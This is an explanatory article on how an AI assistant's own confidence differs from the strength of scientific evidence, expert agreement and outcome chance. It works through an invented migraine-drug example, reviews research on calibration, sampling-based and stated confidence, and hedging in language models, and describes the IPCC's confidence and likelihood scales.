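# Distinguishing an AI's own uncertainty from uncertainty in the scientific evidence

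## Three kinds of uncertainty in one answer

When an AI assistant hedges its answer to a scientific question, the doubt can come from the assistant, the science or the outcome itself. The assistant may have its facts wrong. The studies may be weak, or experts may disagree about them. Some outcomes also depend partly on chance, so even a person who knew all the relevant science could not say how a particular case would turn out. A listener who hears only "it's uncertain" cannot tell which of these the assistant means.

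An invented example shows all three kinds of uncertainty. A person with frequent migraines asks an AI assistant, "If I take this drug, will it halve my migraine days?" Without looking anything up, the assistant recalls trials in which 50% of patients responded, meaning that their migraine days fell by at least half. The probability that it recalls the literature correctly is 0.9. If it does, the probability that the trials give the true response rate is 0.8. In every other case, the true rate is 30%. The question itself is an ordinary one. *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (CBS News, 2026) covers OpenAI's announcement of a dedicated health space in its chatbot.

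### Where each kind enters the sum

The 0.9 describes the assistant. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question and the answer so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), adds one of them and repeats the step. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole answer as a string of words, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, set out. Nothing in the process requires a model to open a journal. What it "recalls" about a migraine trial is whatever its training left behind, which may be the published result, a blend of two results or a plausible number with no trial behind it. Model confidence means how probable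 it is, by the model's own lights, that the answer it gives is correct. Here the answer at stake is that half the patients in the trials responded, and the model confidence is 0.9. (How researchers get such a figure out of a model is a matter for the next section.)

The 0.8 represents the strength of the evidence from the trials, meaning how well the available studies support the claim, given their type, amount, quality and consistency. Even if an AI remembered the literature perfectly, the literature could still be wrong, because the trials may have been small, badly run, or done on patients unlike the one asking. Evidence strength is written as a single number here for convenience. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty about a fact or number from indirect uncertainty about the quality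 of the underlying knowledge, and notes that people generally express the indirect kind as a list of caveats or a graded scale.

The response rates involve outcome chance, the probability of a result that even someone who knows the relevant science cannot predict. If the true rate is 50%, half of the patients respond, and nobody can say before the first dose whether this patient will be one of them.

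The probability that the assistant remembers the trials correctly and the trials are right is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining 0.28 is made up of a 0.18 probability (0.9 × 0.2) that it correctly remembers misleading trials and a 0.10 probability that it misremembers the trials.

| Case | Probability | True response rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory right, trials right | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.360 |
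| Memory right, trials misleading | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| Memory wrong | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| All cases | 1.00 | | 0.444 |

The overall probability is 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.444, which averages over all three kinds of uncertainty. It is the right answer to the patient's question on the information given, but nobody can tell from it how much each kind of uncertainty contributed. The figure would be the same if the drug's response rate had been established beyond doubt as exactly 44.4% and the AI recalled it perfectly.

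### A settled fact at the same 44.4%

The same would be true of a question that involves no chance. Suppose someone asks the assistant which of the twelve cranial nerves is the trigeminal, the main sensory nerve of the face. Anatomists settled the numbering long ago, and the trigeminal is the fifth. The assistant only half remembers this, so it gives "the fifth" a probability of 0.444 and spreads the rest over other numbers.

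All of the doubt about the nerve is the assistant's own, and checking an anatomy textbook raises the probability from 44.4% to 100%. Looking things up helps the migraine patient much less. If the assistant finds the trials and they match its memory, the overall probability rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. If its memory was wrong, the probability falls to 0.30. Even if a large, careful trial then established beyond doubt that the true rate was 50%, the patient would still have to take the drug to find out whether it worked for them. When the assistant says "it's uncertain" about the nerve, it means that it should check, but when it says so about the drug, it mostly means that nobody knows yet, and checking would help only a little.

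Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, draw the same contrast by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could settle only the question about the word by checking a dictionary (it means head). They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. It starts to matter when the person can refuse, wait or find out more, and a patient considering a prescription can usually do all three.

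### Belief, calibration and hedges

The figures in the example are all probabilities, but not all of the same kind. The 50% is a frequency, the number of patients who responded divided by the total number of patients. The 0.9 is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly the available information supports a claim. It can't be a frequency because the assistant's memory of these particular trials is either right or wrong. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in distinguishing these two notions of probability. Both follow the same rules of arithmetic, which is why the calculation above could multiply one by the other.

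Researchers can still test degrees of belief by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. If an assistant is well calibrated, nine in ten of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are true. Liu and colleagues write this condition as E[f | C = c] = c for every c, where C is the stated confidence and f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

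Recent models can fall well short of this on scientific material. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a series of real experimental results from biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses had direct experimental support. A forecaster who always said 0.5 would get a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and result, where lower is better) of 0.25, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than that. When given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they still ranked the supported one higher about three times in four. Their scores were poor mostly because the probabilities they stated were systematically too low. The same team trained a smaller open model with a score that rewards accurate probabilities,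 which improved both its calibration and its ranking.

Better calibration alone, however, would not separate the migraine question from the nerve question. If the assistant is perfectly calibrated and gives 44.4% to its answer on a thousand questions of each type, about 444 answers of each type will be true. A calibration test on the overall probability would therefore produce the same score for both types.

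Most conversations contain hedges instead of figures. Hedges are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "I'm not sure". They can be an imprecise guide to the amount of doubt. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists a mean probability of 0.710 with the phrase "I think" and 0.677 with "almost certain" for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a set of science exam questions. Most readers would expect "almost certain" to have a much higher probability than "I think". A hedge such as "probably" also doesn't show where the doubt comes from.

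### Missing knowledge and chance

Statisticians have names for the difference between the coin and the Swahili word. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty (usually "aleatoric" in machine-learning papers) comes from chance. Van der Bles and colleagues describe them as what we "don't know" and what we "can't know". They give the example of a person who flips a coin and covers it before looking. Before the flip, nobody can know the result. Afterwards the result is fixed, and the person could see it by lifting their hand. The probability of heads is still ½, but the uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic.

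This is why outcome chance differs from the other two kinds. Doubt about the assistant's memory and doubt about the trials are both epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would reduce them. A trial result that the assistant misremembers can still be looked up, whereas no one knows a true response rate that the trials failed to establish. Even after both doubts are resolved, the patient still faces a response rate of 50% or 30%, which more reading will not change.

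Researchers who study language models do not always draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the same place. Liu and colleagues trace aleatoric uncertainty in language models mainly to training data with "inconsistencies, biases, and contradicting information". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also links aleatoric uncertainty to data, and lists conflicting and outdated information among the sources of uncertainty. This makes some sense for a program that predicts text, because if half of the papers report one result and half another, the conflict looks like noise. But the label is wrong for a patient, because conflicting trials are a gap in knowledge that a better trial could close. An assistant that treated the conflict as chance would tell people that nothing more could be learned. From here on, uncertainty from weak or conflicting evidence therefore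 counts as epistemic.

The definition of chance is also somewhat loose. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that some authors define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness and then, in the same work, as uncertainty that more information cannot reduce. These definitions are not quite the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a new measurement can separate cases that previously overlapped. If a new blood test identified the migraine patients who respond to the drug, part of what now counts as chance would become something a doctor could test for. Outcome chance therefore depends on what science can currently measure.

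Doubt about the science should be divided further into the strength of the evidence and expert agreement, which is how far qualified researchers accept a stated claim. The two don't always match. Neurologists might all accept that one drug works because of long clinical experience and one small trial. They might disagree about another drug despite several large trials, because some of them think the trial patients were healthier than their own. It would be false to say that "experts disagree" about the first drug or that "there is little evidence" about the second. Van der Bles and colleagues list expert disagreement as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside sampling variation, poor measurement and limited knowledge of the underlying process. They think experiments should test whether audiences react differently to disagreement than to, say, difficulty in measurement. The 0.8 in the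 migraine example doesn't show how far experts agree. It could describe a field in which everyone has the same mild doubt about the trials, or one in which most experts trust them completely and a few do not trust them at all.

### What should the assistant say?

The assistant has to convey all of this in a sentence or two. "About 44%" is correct but gives no reasons. "I'm not sure" suggests that a better-informed assistant would know, but most of the doubt would remain even if the assistant's memory were perfect. "Half of patients respond" omits the possibility that the assistant has misremembered or that the trials are misleading. A fuller answer might be: "As far as I recall, about half of the patients in the trials responded, but that figure is worth checking. The true rate could be nearer three in ten if the trials were too favourable, and nobody can tell in advance whether this patient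 will respond."

The companies that build assistants give only partial guidance on this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks its model to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. That rule concerns the amount of confidence, so it would permit a bare "44%". OpenAI (2025) goes further in the October edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, by listing five causes of uncertainty: limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear instructions, questions that the nature of the world leaves without a definitive answer, and future outcomes that are inherently uncertain. The first two concern the assistant's own limits, and the last includes chance in what happens to the patient. The list has no separate entry for weak evidence or expert disagreement. OpenAI reorganised the document around five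 values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

It is also unclear whether everyone should get the same answer. A neurologist who asks about the drug can check the assistant's memory in a minute and is probably a better judge of the trials than the assistant is, so the names and sizes of the trials may be more useful to her than any overall figure. A patient may be unable to check the assistant's memory or judge the trials, and may mainly want to know whether the drug is worth trying. OpenAI's 2025 text advises expressing uncertainty whenever it would influence what the user does, and avoiding percentages unless someone asks for them. Anthropic allows its model to withhold the odds of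 a treatment's success from a person with a difficult diagnosis who does not want to hear them, but not to create a false impression of them. Who is asking does not change the strength of the trials or the drug's chance of working, so the wording can depend on the audience but the underlying figures should not. It is harder to say whether the assistant may leave one of the three kinds of uncertainty out of the patient's version, and if so which.

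## What it means for a model to be confident in its answer

The migraine example assumed that the assistant was 90% confident in its memory of the trials. With a real model, a researcher has to obtain that figure. They can read the probabilities the model gives to its words, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is. These methods often produce different figures for the same answer. Philosophers also dispute whether a language model has degrees of belief at all, and if it has none, it is unclear what the figures measure.

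*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence from the estimators that researchers use to approximate it. Confidence here means the model's credence, or degree of belief, that an answer is correct. This credence can be expressed as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is correct. If the assistant is 90% confident that it remembers the trials correctly, the fair price is 90 cents.

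### Confidence in which claim?

Confidence always has an object. The assistant is 90% confident that half of the trial patients responded, which is different from being 90% confident in the drug. The numbers in the example give it a different confidence in each of three claims:

| Claim | Model confidence |
|---|---|
| Half of the patients in the trials responded | 0.90 |
| The drug's true response rate is 50% | 0.72 |
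| This patient will respond | 0.444 |

If the patient asks "How confident are you?", the assistant could honestly reply with any of the three, and the patient cannot tell which one it has given.

A model can also be confident in a claim about the evidence, as in "I am sure the evidence is weak." If an assistant puts 0.95 on the claim that only two small trials of a drug exist, it would be wrong to soften the sentence to "the evidence may be weak". A model can also be unsure about strong evidence. It might give only even odds that a large and careful set of trials exists because it recalls them only partly. Similarly, a model that answers "44%" every time the patient asks is consistent about a probability, although the patient's outcome is still open. Each measure below applies to whatever claim is in the prompt, and none of them shows whether the model can name the source of its doubt.

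### The probability of the words

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some companies return these probabilities with the answer, and others hide them.

The product of a model's token probabilities is a poor guide to its confidence in a claim. The product shrinks with every extra word. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) give the example of a sequence of fifty words, each with a probability of 0.8, whose product is about 0.000014. The product also depends on phrasing, because the probability is split between "half", "50%" and "one in two" even though any of them would do. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), which tests confidence measures on machine translation, uses the probability of each token and the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary.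 Entropy is also calculated over words, so it can rise when a model is only choosing between synonyms.

One way round both problems is to ask a question that needs only a one-token answer. Suppose the prompt is "Did half of the patients in the trials respond?" and the model gives these invented probabilities to its first token: 0.60 to "Yes", 0.15 to equivalents such as "yes" and "sure", 0.10 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.10 to "probably", and 0.05 to words that make no sense there. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such a list into a confidence, and reject them all:

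- Taking "Yes" alone gives 0.60, but nothing makes "Yes" a better sign of agreement than "sure".
- Adding the equivalents gives 0.75, but the totals for yes and no then fall short of 1.
- Dividing the yes total by the yes and no totals together gives 0.75 / 0.85 = 0.88, but this discards "probably", which is a reasonable answer to the question.

They see no obvious way to include "probably", because the word's meaning expresses one degree of confidence and its token probability expresses another. Rewording the question ("Is it true that half of the patients responded?") can change the probabilities again, and there is no particular reason to treat any one wording as the right one.

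Most assistants have gone through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) compared tuned models with their untuned versions on multiple-choice questions. The tuned models tended to put nearly all of the probability on a single option, even when they were wrong. The mismatch between probability and accuracy was worse on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on recall questions. Some models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 family, showed less of this. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in the developers' training methods, which are mostly secret, explain why.

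### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to make the model answer again and see whether it changes its mind. The model answers the same question several times, and a second program sorts the answers by meaning, so that "half", "50%" and "one in two" go into one group. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is in bits. It is 0 when every answer means the same thing and 1 when the answers split evenly between two meanings.

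Suppose the assistant answers the question about the trials ten times, with eight answers of "50%" and two of "30%". Then

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.72 bits.

(The match with the 0.72 in the table above is a coincidence.) A simpler measure of confidence is the share of the most common answer, which here is 0.8.

Published entropy figures are not always comparable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of semantic entropy that averages the logarithms over the groups without weighting them by p. This version would give 1.32 bits for the same split of eight and two, because the rare answer counts as much as the common one.

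Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that gives "50%" nine times out of ten in the long run will give it exactly eight times in about 19% of batches of ten, so getting eight can't distinguish a confidence of 0.8 from the 0.9 in the example. More samples would help, but each one requires generating another full answer.

The result depends on a setting called temperature, too. A model first gives each possible token a raw score x, and then turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

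pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σ exp(xᵢ/T),

where T is the temperature. A low T exaggerates the differences between scores. If "50%" and "30%" were single tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 they would have 0.94 and 0.06, and the entropy would fall from 0.72 to 0.32 bits. Nothing the model has learned would have changed. Keeling and Street point out that whoever runs the model chooses this setting, whereas a belief ought to belong to the model. They suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the tokens instead of only the likeliest. Even then, they find no account of why the spread of answers should reveal a degree of belief.

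A more serious weakness for users is that semantic entropy cannot detect an error the model repeats every time. Suppose the published response rate was 40%, but the assistant learned "50%" in training, perhaps because many websites had copied the same mistake. If it answers "50%" ten times out of ten, there is one group, p is 1, log₂ 1 is 0, and the semantic entropy is 0 bits, exactly as it would be if the answer were right. The formula compares the answers only with each other, so taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not reveal the error, and someone would have to look up the trials to find it.

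Experiments on exam-style questions give fairly encouraging evidence that a model's wrong answers tend to vary, at least when each question has one checkable answer. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long answers to science and arithmetic questions from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took ten answers to each prompt and compared four ways of measuring confidence. The share of answers that agreed was the best calibrated measure, and each model's answers varied more on harder questions. Müller and colleagues warn that the method takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to open-ended questions, where a program can't easily identify which answers mean the same thing. Questions from migraine patients are often open-ended.

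### The confidence a model states

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it, and most users have no other way. They can request a number or let the model use its own words. Either way, the model generates the reply one token at a time, like any other text. The reply may reflect the probabilities that produced the answer, or only the way people usually talk about being sure.

On medical exam questions, models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested nine models of the time, including GPT-4o, on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each model gave the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability of the letter's token. They scored each measure by the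 chance that it was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and GPT-3.5 typically stated a confidence of 100. Token probability scored between 0.70 and 0.87, and it beat stated confidence for every model.

That result is compatible with the finding that tuning pushes token probabilities towards a single option, because right answers can have higher probabilities than wrong ones even if nearly all the probabilities are too high. With GPT-4o, the best cut-off for token probability was so high that it rounded to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66% of the time. The probability was therefore useful for deciding which answers to check, even though many answers below the cut-off had probabilities far above their real chance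 of being right.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the broadest test of whether the two kinds of confidence are correlated. They gave 30 open-weight models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that rating with the probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.48 for averages over whole tasks and models, but a user needs to know about a single answer.

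Tuning made the ratings less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which is found by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The error was 0.287 for the tuned models' ratings and 0.191 for the untuned models' ratings. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link to the token probabilities. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

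If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Müller and colleagues found cases close to this and recommend looking at the full plot of confidence against accuracy. In their tests, the confidence levels that tuned models stated had no meaningful relationship with whether the answers were right. The gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

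These results describe how developers have trained models so far. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a small Qwen model to state an uncertainty that follows the spread of its own answers. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much they differed in meaning, and used answers known to be right or wrong to convert that spread into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a similar number. The calibration error fell from 42% to 7.2% on general-knowledge questions and from 32% to about 3% on arithmetic problems outside the training data, although on the arithmetic problems the model remained only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Like sampling itself, this type of training misses errors that the model repeats every time, because the spread is then small and the model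 is rewarded for stating high confidence.

### Whether hedges follow any of these measures

People and models rarely state their confidence as a number in ordinary conversation, so hedges matter more there. In 2024 Yona and colleagues made the first systematic comparison between models' hedges and the agreement among their repeated answers, and found that the two did not match, whatever the prompt. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) build on that work in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* and report better results. They collected people's ratings of hedged sentences, trained a small program to convert hedges into numbers, and compared the numbers with whether the answers were right. Telling a model to hedge when unsure helped. For one large Qwen model on a set of short factual questions, the chance of a right answer sounding more confident than a wrong one rose from 0.51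 to 0.70. Hedges can therefore help indicate whether an answer is right, but this result does not show whether they follow the model's internal confidence.

Both studies judged the hedges by what people take them to mean. A model could use "perhaps" in an unusual way and still use it consistently, in which case a reader could learn the code. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence they sampled further answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's internal confidence in it. Averaging this over all the sentences that contain "perhaps" gives the confidence that "perhaps" stands for in that model on that task. They treated the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own and then calculated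 seven measures of stability:

| Measure | What it compares | Range over the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a task | A marker's usual confidence and the confidence in new sentences from the same task | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Error across tasks | The same, with the usual confidence taken from a different task | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Drift of a marker | One marker's confidence on different tasks, relative to its average | 0.11 to 0.40 |
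| Spread between markers | Different markers on one task, relative to their average | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Rank correlation | The order of the markers on different tasks | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Link to accuracy | A marker's confidence and the model's accuracy, task by task | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Link to human reading | A marker's confidence and how well the wording, as people read it, fits the model's confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

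A useful code would have low errors, low drift and a high spread between markers. The errors within a task are small, but so is the spread, which makes low errors easier to achieve. If "probably" and "perhaps" both stand for about 0.8, a reader can predict the confidence behind either word but learns almost nothing from the choice between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest errors and is tied for the lowest spread. Larger models within a family were generally more stable, but they did not separate their markers any better.

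Removing the unhedged sentences lowers the rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changes for one small Qwen model. Most of the consistent ordering therefore came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The migraine patient could take an assistant's "probably" as a weak sign that its answers vary more than when it doesn't hedge, but would learn little more if it said "perhaps" instead. Some hedges may not reflect the model's confidence at all, since a model can copy them from the cautious prose in its training text.

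### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model does not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 60 and declines the other 40. Its rate is 60%, because it guessed wrongly on 60 of the remaining 100 questions. Suppose another model answers only 400 correctly, guesses wrongly on 120 and declines 480. Its rate is only 20%, but it gives twice as many wrong answers. The rate also doesn't show how confident a model was in any particular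 guess. A model could have a high rate because it cannot tell what it doesn't know, or because it can tell and answers anyway.

### Whether models have degrees of belief

This leaves open whether a model has a degree of belief corresponding to its confidence figures. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence mostly mean the word literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about themselves, and some worry that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model's real confidence could differ from the number it gives.

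Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have such confidence. The main evidence comes from probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and predict, better than chance, whether the sentence it is processing is true. The model therefore contains information about truth. But a probe could succeed even if the internal states were something other than beliefs, and a state that marks a sentence as true or false need not come in degrees, as credences do. Keeling and Street also conclude that even if models have credences, the standard ways of measuring them could be inaccurate.

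Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, are more willing to attribute beliefs to at least some models. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, while imagining something false is not a mistake. On their view, a model trained only to predict text succeeds when it matches the text, true or not, so its internal states are not beliefs even if they represent the world. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving those states truth as a goal. The paper also proposes reading the strength of a belief directly from next-token probabilities, a step that Keeling and Street find hard to justify. There is some tension between these two positions, because experiments have found that the tuning that could turn a model's states into beliefs often makes its token probabilities less informative.

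Beliefs should also be consistent with each other. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report credences that obey the basic axioms of probability. Those axioms require, for example, that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. People break these rules too, but we do not usually conclude that they have no beliefs.

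*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats confidence as a question about prediction. The researchers gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision. The researchers then looked for a single number between 0 and 1 for each case that would account for all the answers, and required that a higher number always make the matching decision more likely. No such number would work if the model's behaviour were inconsistent.

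For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, ranked the others correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Allowing a second number per case brought no detectable improvement. The prompts expressed the same decision rule in different ways, such as acting when the probability exceeds one third, or treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often behaved differently depending on the wording. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plotted this, stayed close to the threshold in its instructions.

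This is the evidence of consistent choices that Keeling and Street thought a purely behavioural notion of credence would need. It does not show whether models have credences as mental states, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that models believe anything. A model can also act consistently on an inaccurate probability, such as those stated in the biology experiments by Igoe and colleagues, which were too low.

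Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, asking directly for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the probability inferred from the model's decisions. This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.135 that Zhang and colleagues found between models' stated confidence and their token probabilities. Part of the explanation is that Zhang and colleagues studied only open-weight models and compared stated confidence with token probabilities rather than decisions. They also asked models to rate their own answers, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked for the probability of an event in the world, such as a player being the werewolf. In the migraine example, the 0.9 for the assistant's memory is a rating of its own answer, and the 0.444 for the patient's response is the probability of an event. A model may be able to report the probability of an event consistently without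 being good at rating its own answers.

Even a consistent confidence figure may depend on the particular reasoning the model happened to produce. Smolin and Wilder had two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from DeepSeek, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two patients who ask the same model the same question could therefore get different levels of confidence, even if the scientific evidence and their circumstances are the same.

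## The strength of the evidence and agreement among experts

An assistant's confidence has no effect on the trials behind the migraine drug. The strength of the evidence depends on how good those trials are, and expert agreement depends on whether neurologists interpret them the same way. Climate scientists and medical researchers have each developed a system of standard terms for these judgements. An assistant could borrow from either, but the two systems use some of the same words for different things.

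Agreement can be high when there is little evidence. For centuries mathematicians were sure that nobody could divide every angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch recalls that people "knew" this long before they had a proof, or even a notion of what a proof of impossibility would be. All they had was a long record of failed attempts. (They were right, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837.)

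Randomised trials of mammography have enrolled about 600,000 women, but researchers still disagree about whether the benefits of breast-cancer screening outweigh its harms. Part of the dispute is about how to weigh a prevented death against unnecessary treatment, which no trial can settle. Nearly all of these researchers would accept that screening finds some tumours earlier. Saying that "experts disagree about screening" is therefore too vague to be useful, because the level of agreement depends on the exact claim.

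Agreement among researchers differs from consistency among studies. Ten small trials with the same design flaw can all give the same result, and a researcher who notices the flaw will still reject that result.

### The IPCC's grid

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, asks its author teams to rate evidence and agreement separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) instructs them to rate the evidence for each key finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

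The team can then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams could reasonably give the same pair of ratings different levels. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report those two ratings and leave out the confidence level. It should also write a "traceable account" of how it reached its judgement, so that a reader can check it.

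"Confidence" here means the grade that scientists give to a finding after reading the literature. Unlike model confidence, it doesn't depend on whether an assistant has information about the finding.

A separate scale covers likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
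| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, when report authors know enough to give one. Authors can use the scale for a future event or for a past trend that scientists have measured imperfectly, so "likely" indicates how probable something is but not whether the doubt is epistemic or aleatory.

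### What the confidence and likelihood scales leave unsaid

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. The guidance for the previous assessment had attached numbers to confidence levels, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made confidence hard to distinguish from likelihood. Under the 2010 rule, "medium confidence" that half of patients respond to a drug means that the studies and the experts give the claim moderate support, not that it has a 50% probability of being true. The 0.8 in the migraine example breaks this rule because the calculation needed a number.

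Another rule forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If large, careful trials show that half of patients respond to the migraine drug, the phrase describes a patient's chances well. If nobody has tested the drug, a person with no reason to favour either answer might also say "fifty-fifty", but the first trial could find a response rate of 10% or 90%. Under the note, a writer in that case should report the limited evidence and low agreement, and give no probability.

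If a finding includes a probability and confidence in it is high or very high, authors can leave the confidence unstated. "Likely" on its own therefore implies "likely, with high confidence", but only readers who know the rule will notice. If an assistant summarising a report shortens "likely (medium confidence)" to "likely", the finding sounds better supported than it is.

When the evidence is overwhelming, the note lets authors drop the qualifiers and state a finding as fact. The member governments, which approve the summaries line by line, sometimes contest these choices. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes the 2021 meeting on the physical science of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on warming. Germany asked why the report called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would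 keep warming more than the ocean surface. The authors replied that natural variability could be high in the near term.

### How the IPCC's authors read their own scales

The 2010 note is still in use. According to *Uncertainty*, the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports both relied on it, with slight elaborations. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) points out that the IPCC had left the framework unchanged despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. The Seventh Assessment Report is now under way. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a committee prepared for a workshop in February and the IPCC has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of the physical science volume for August to October, so the wording will not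 be final for some time.

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of scientists contributing to the Sixth Assessment cycle. The scientists were shown seven of the nine cells in the grid and asked what confidence level, if any, they would assign. Between 210 and 247 people answered for each cell. Confidence rose with both ratings, in line with the note, but evidence counted for slightly more than agreement. Kause and colleagues suggest that this may be because the note explains how to judge evidence in more detail than how to judge agreement.

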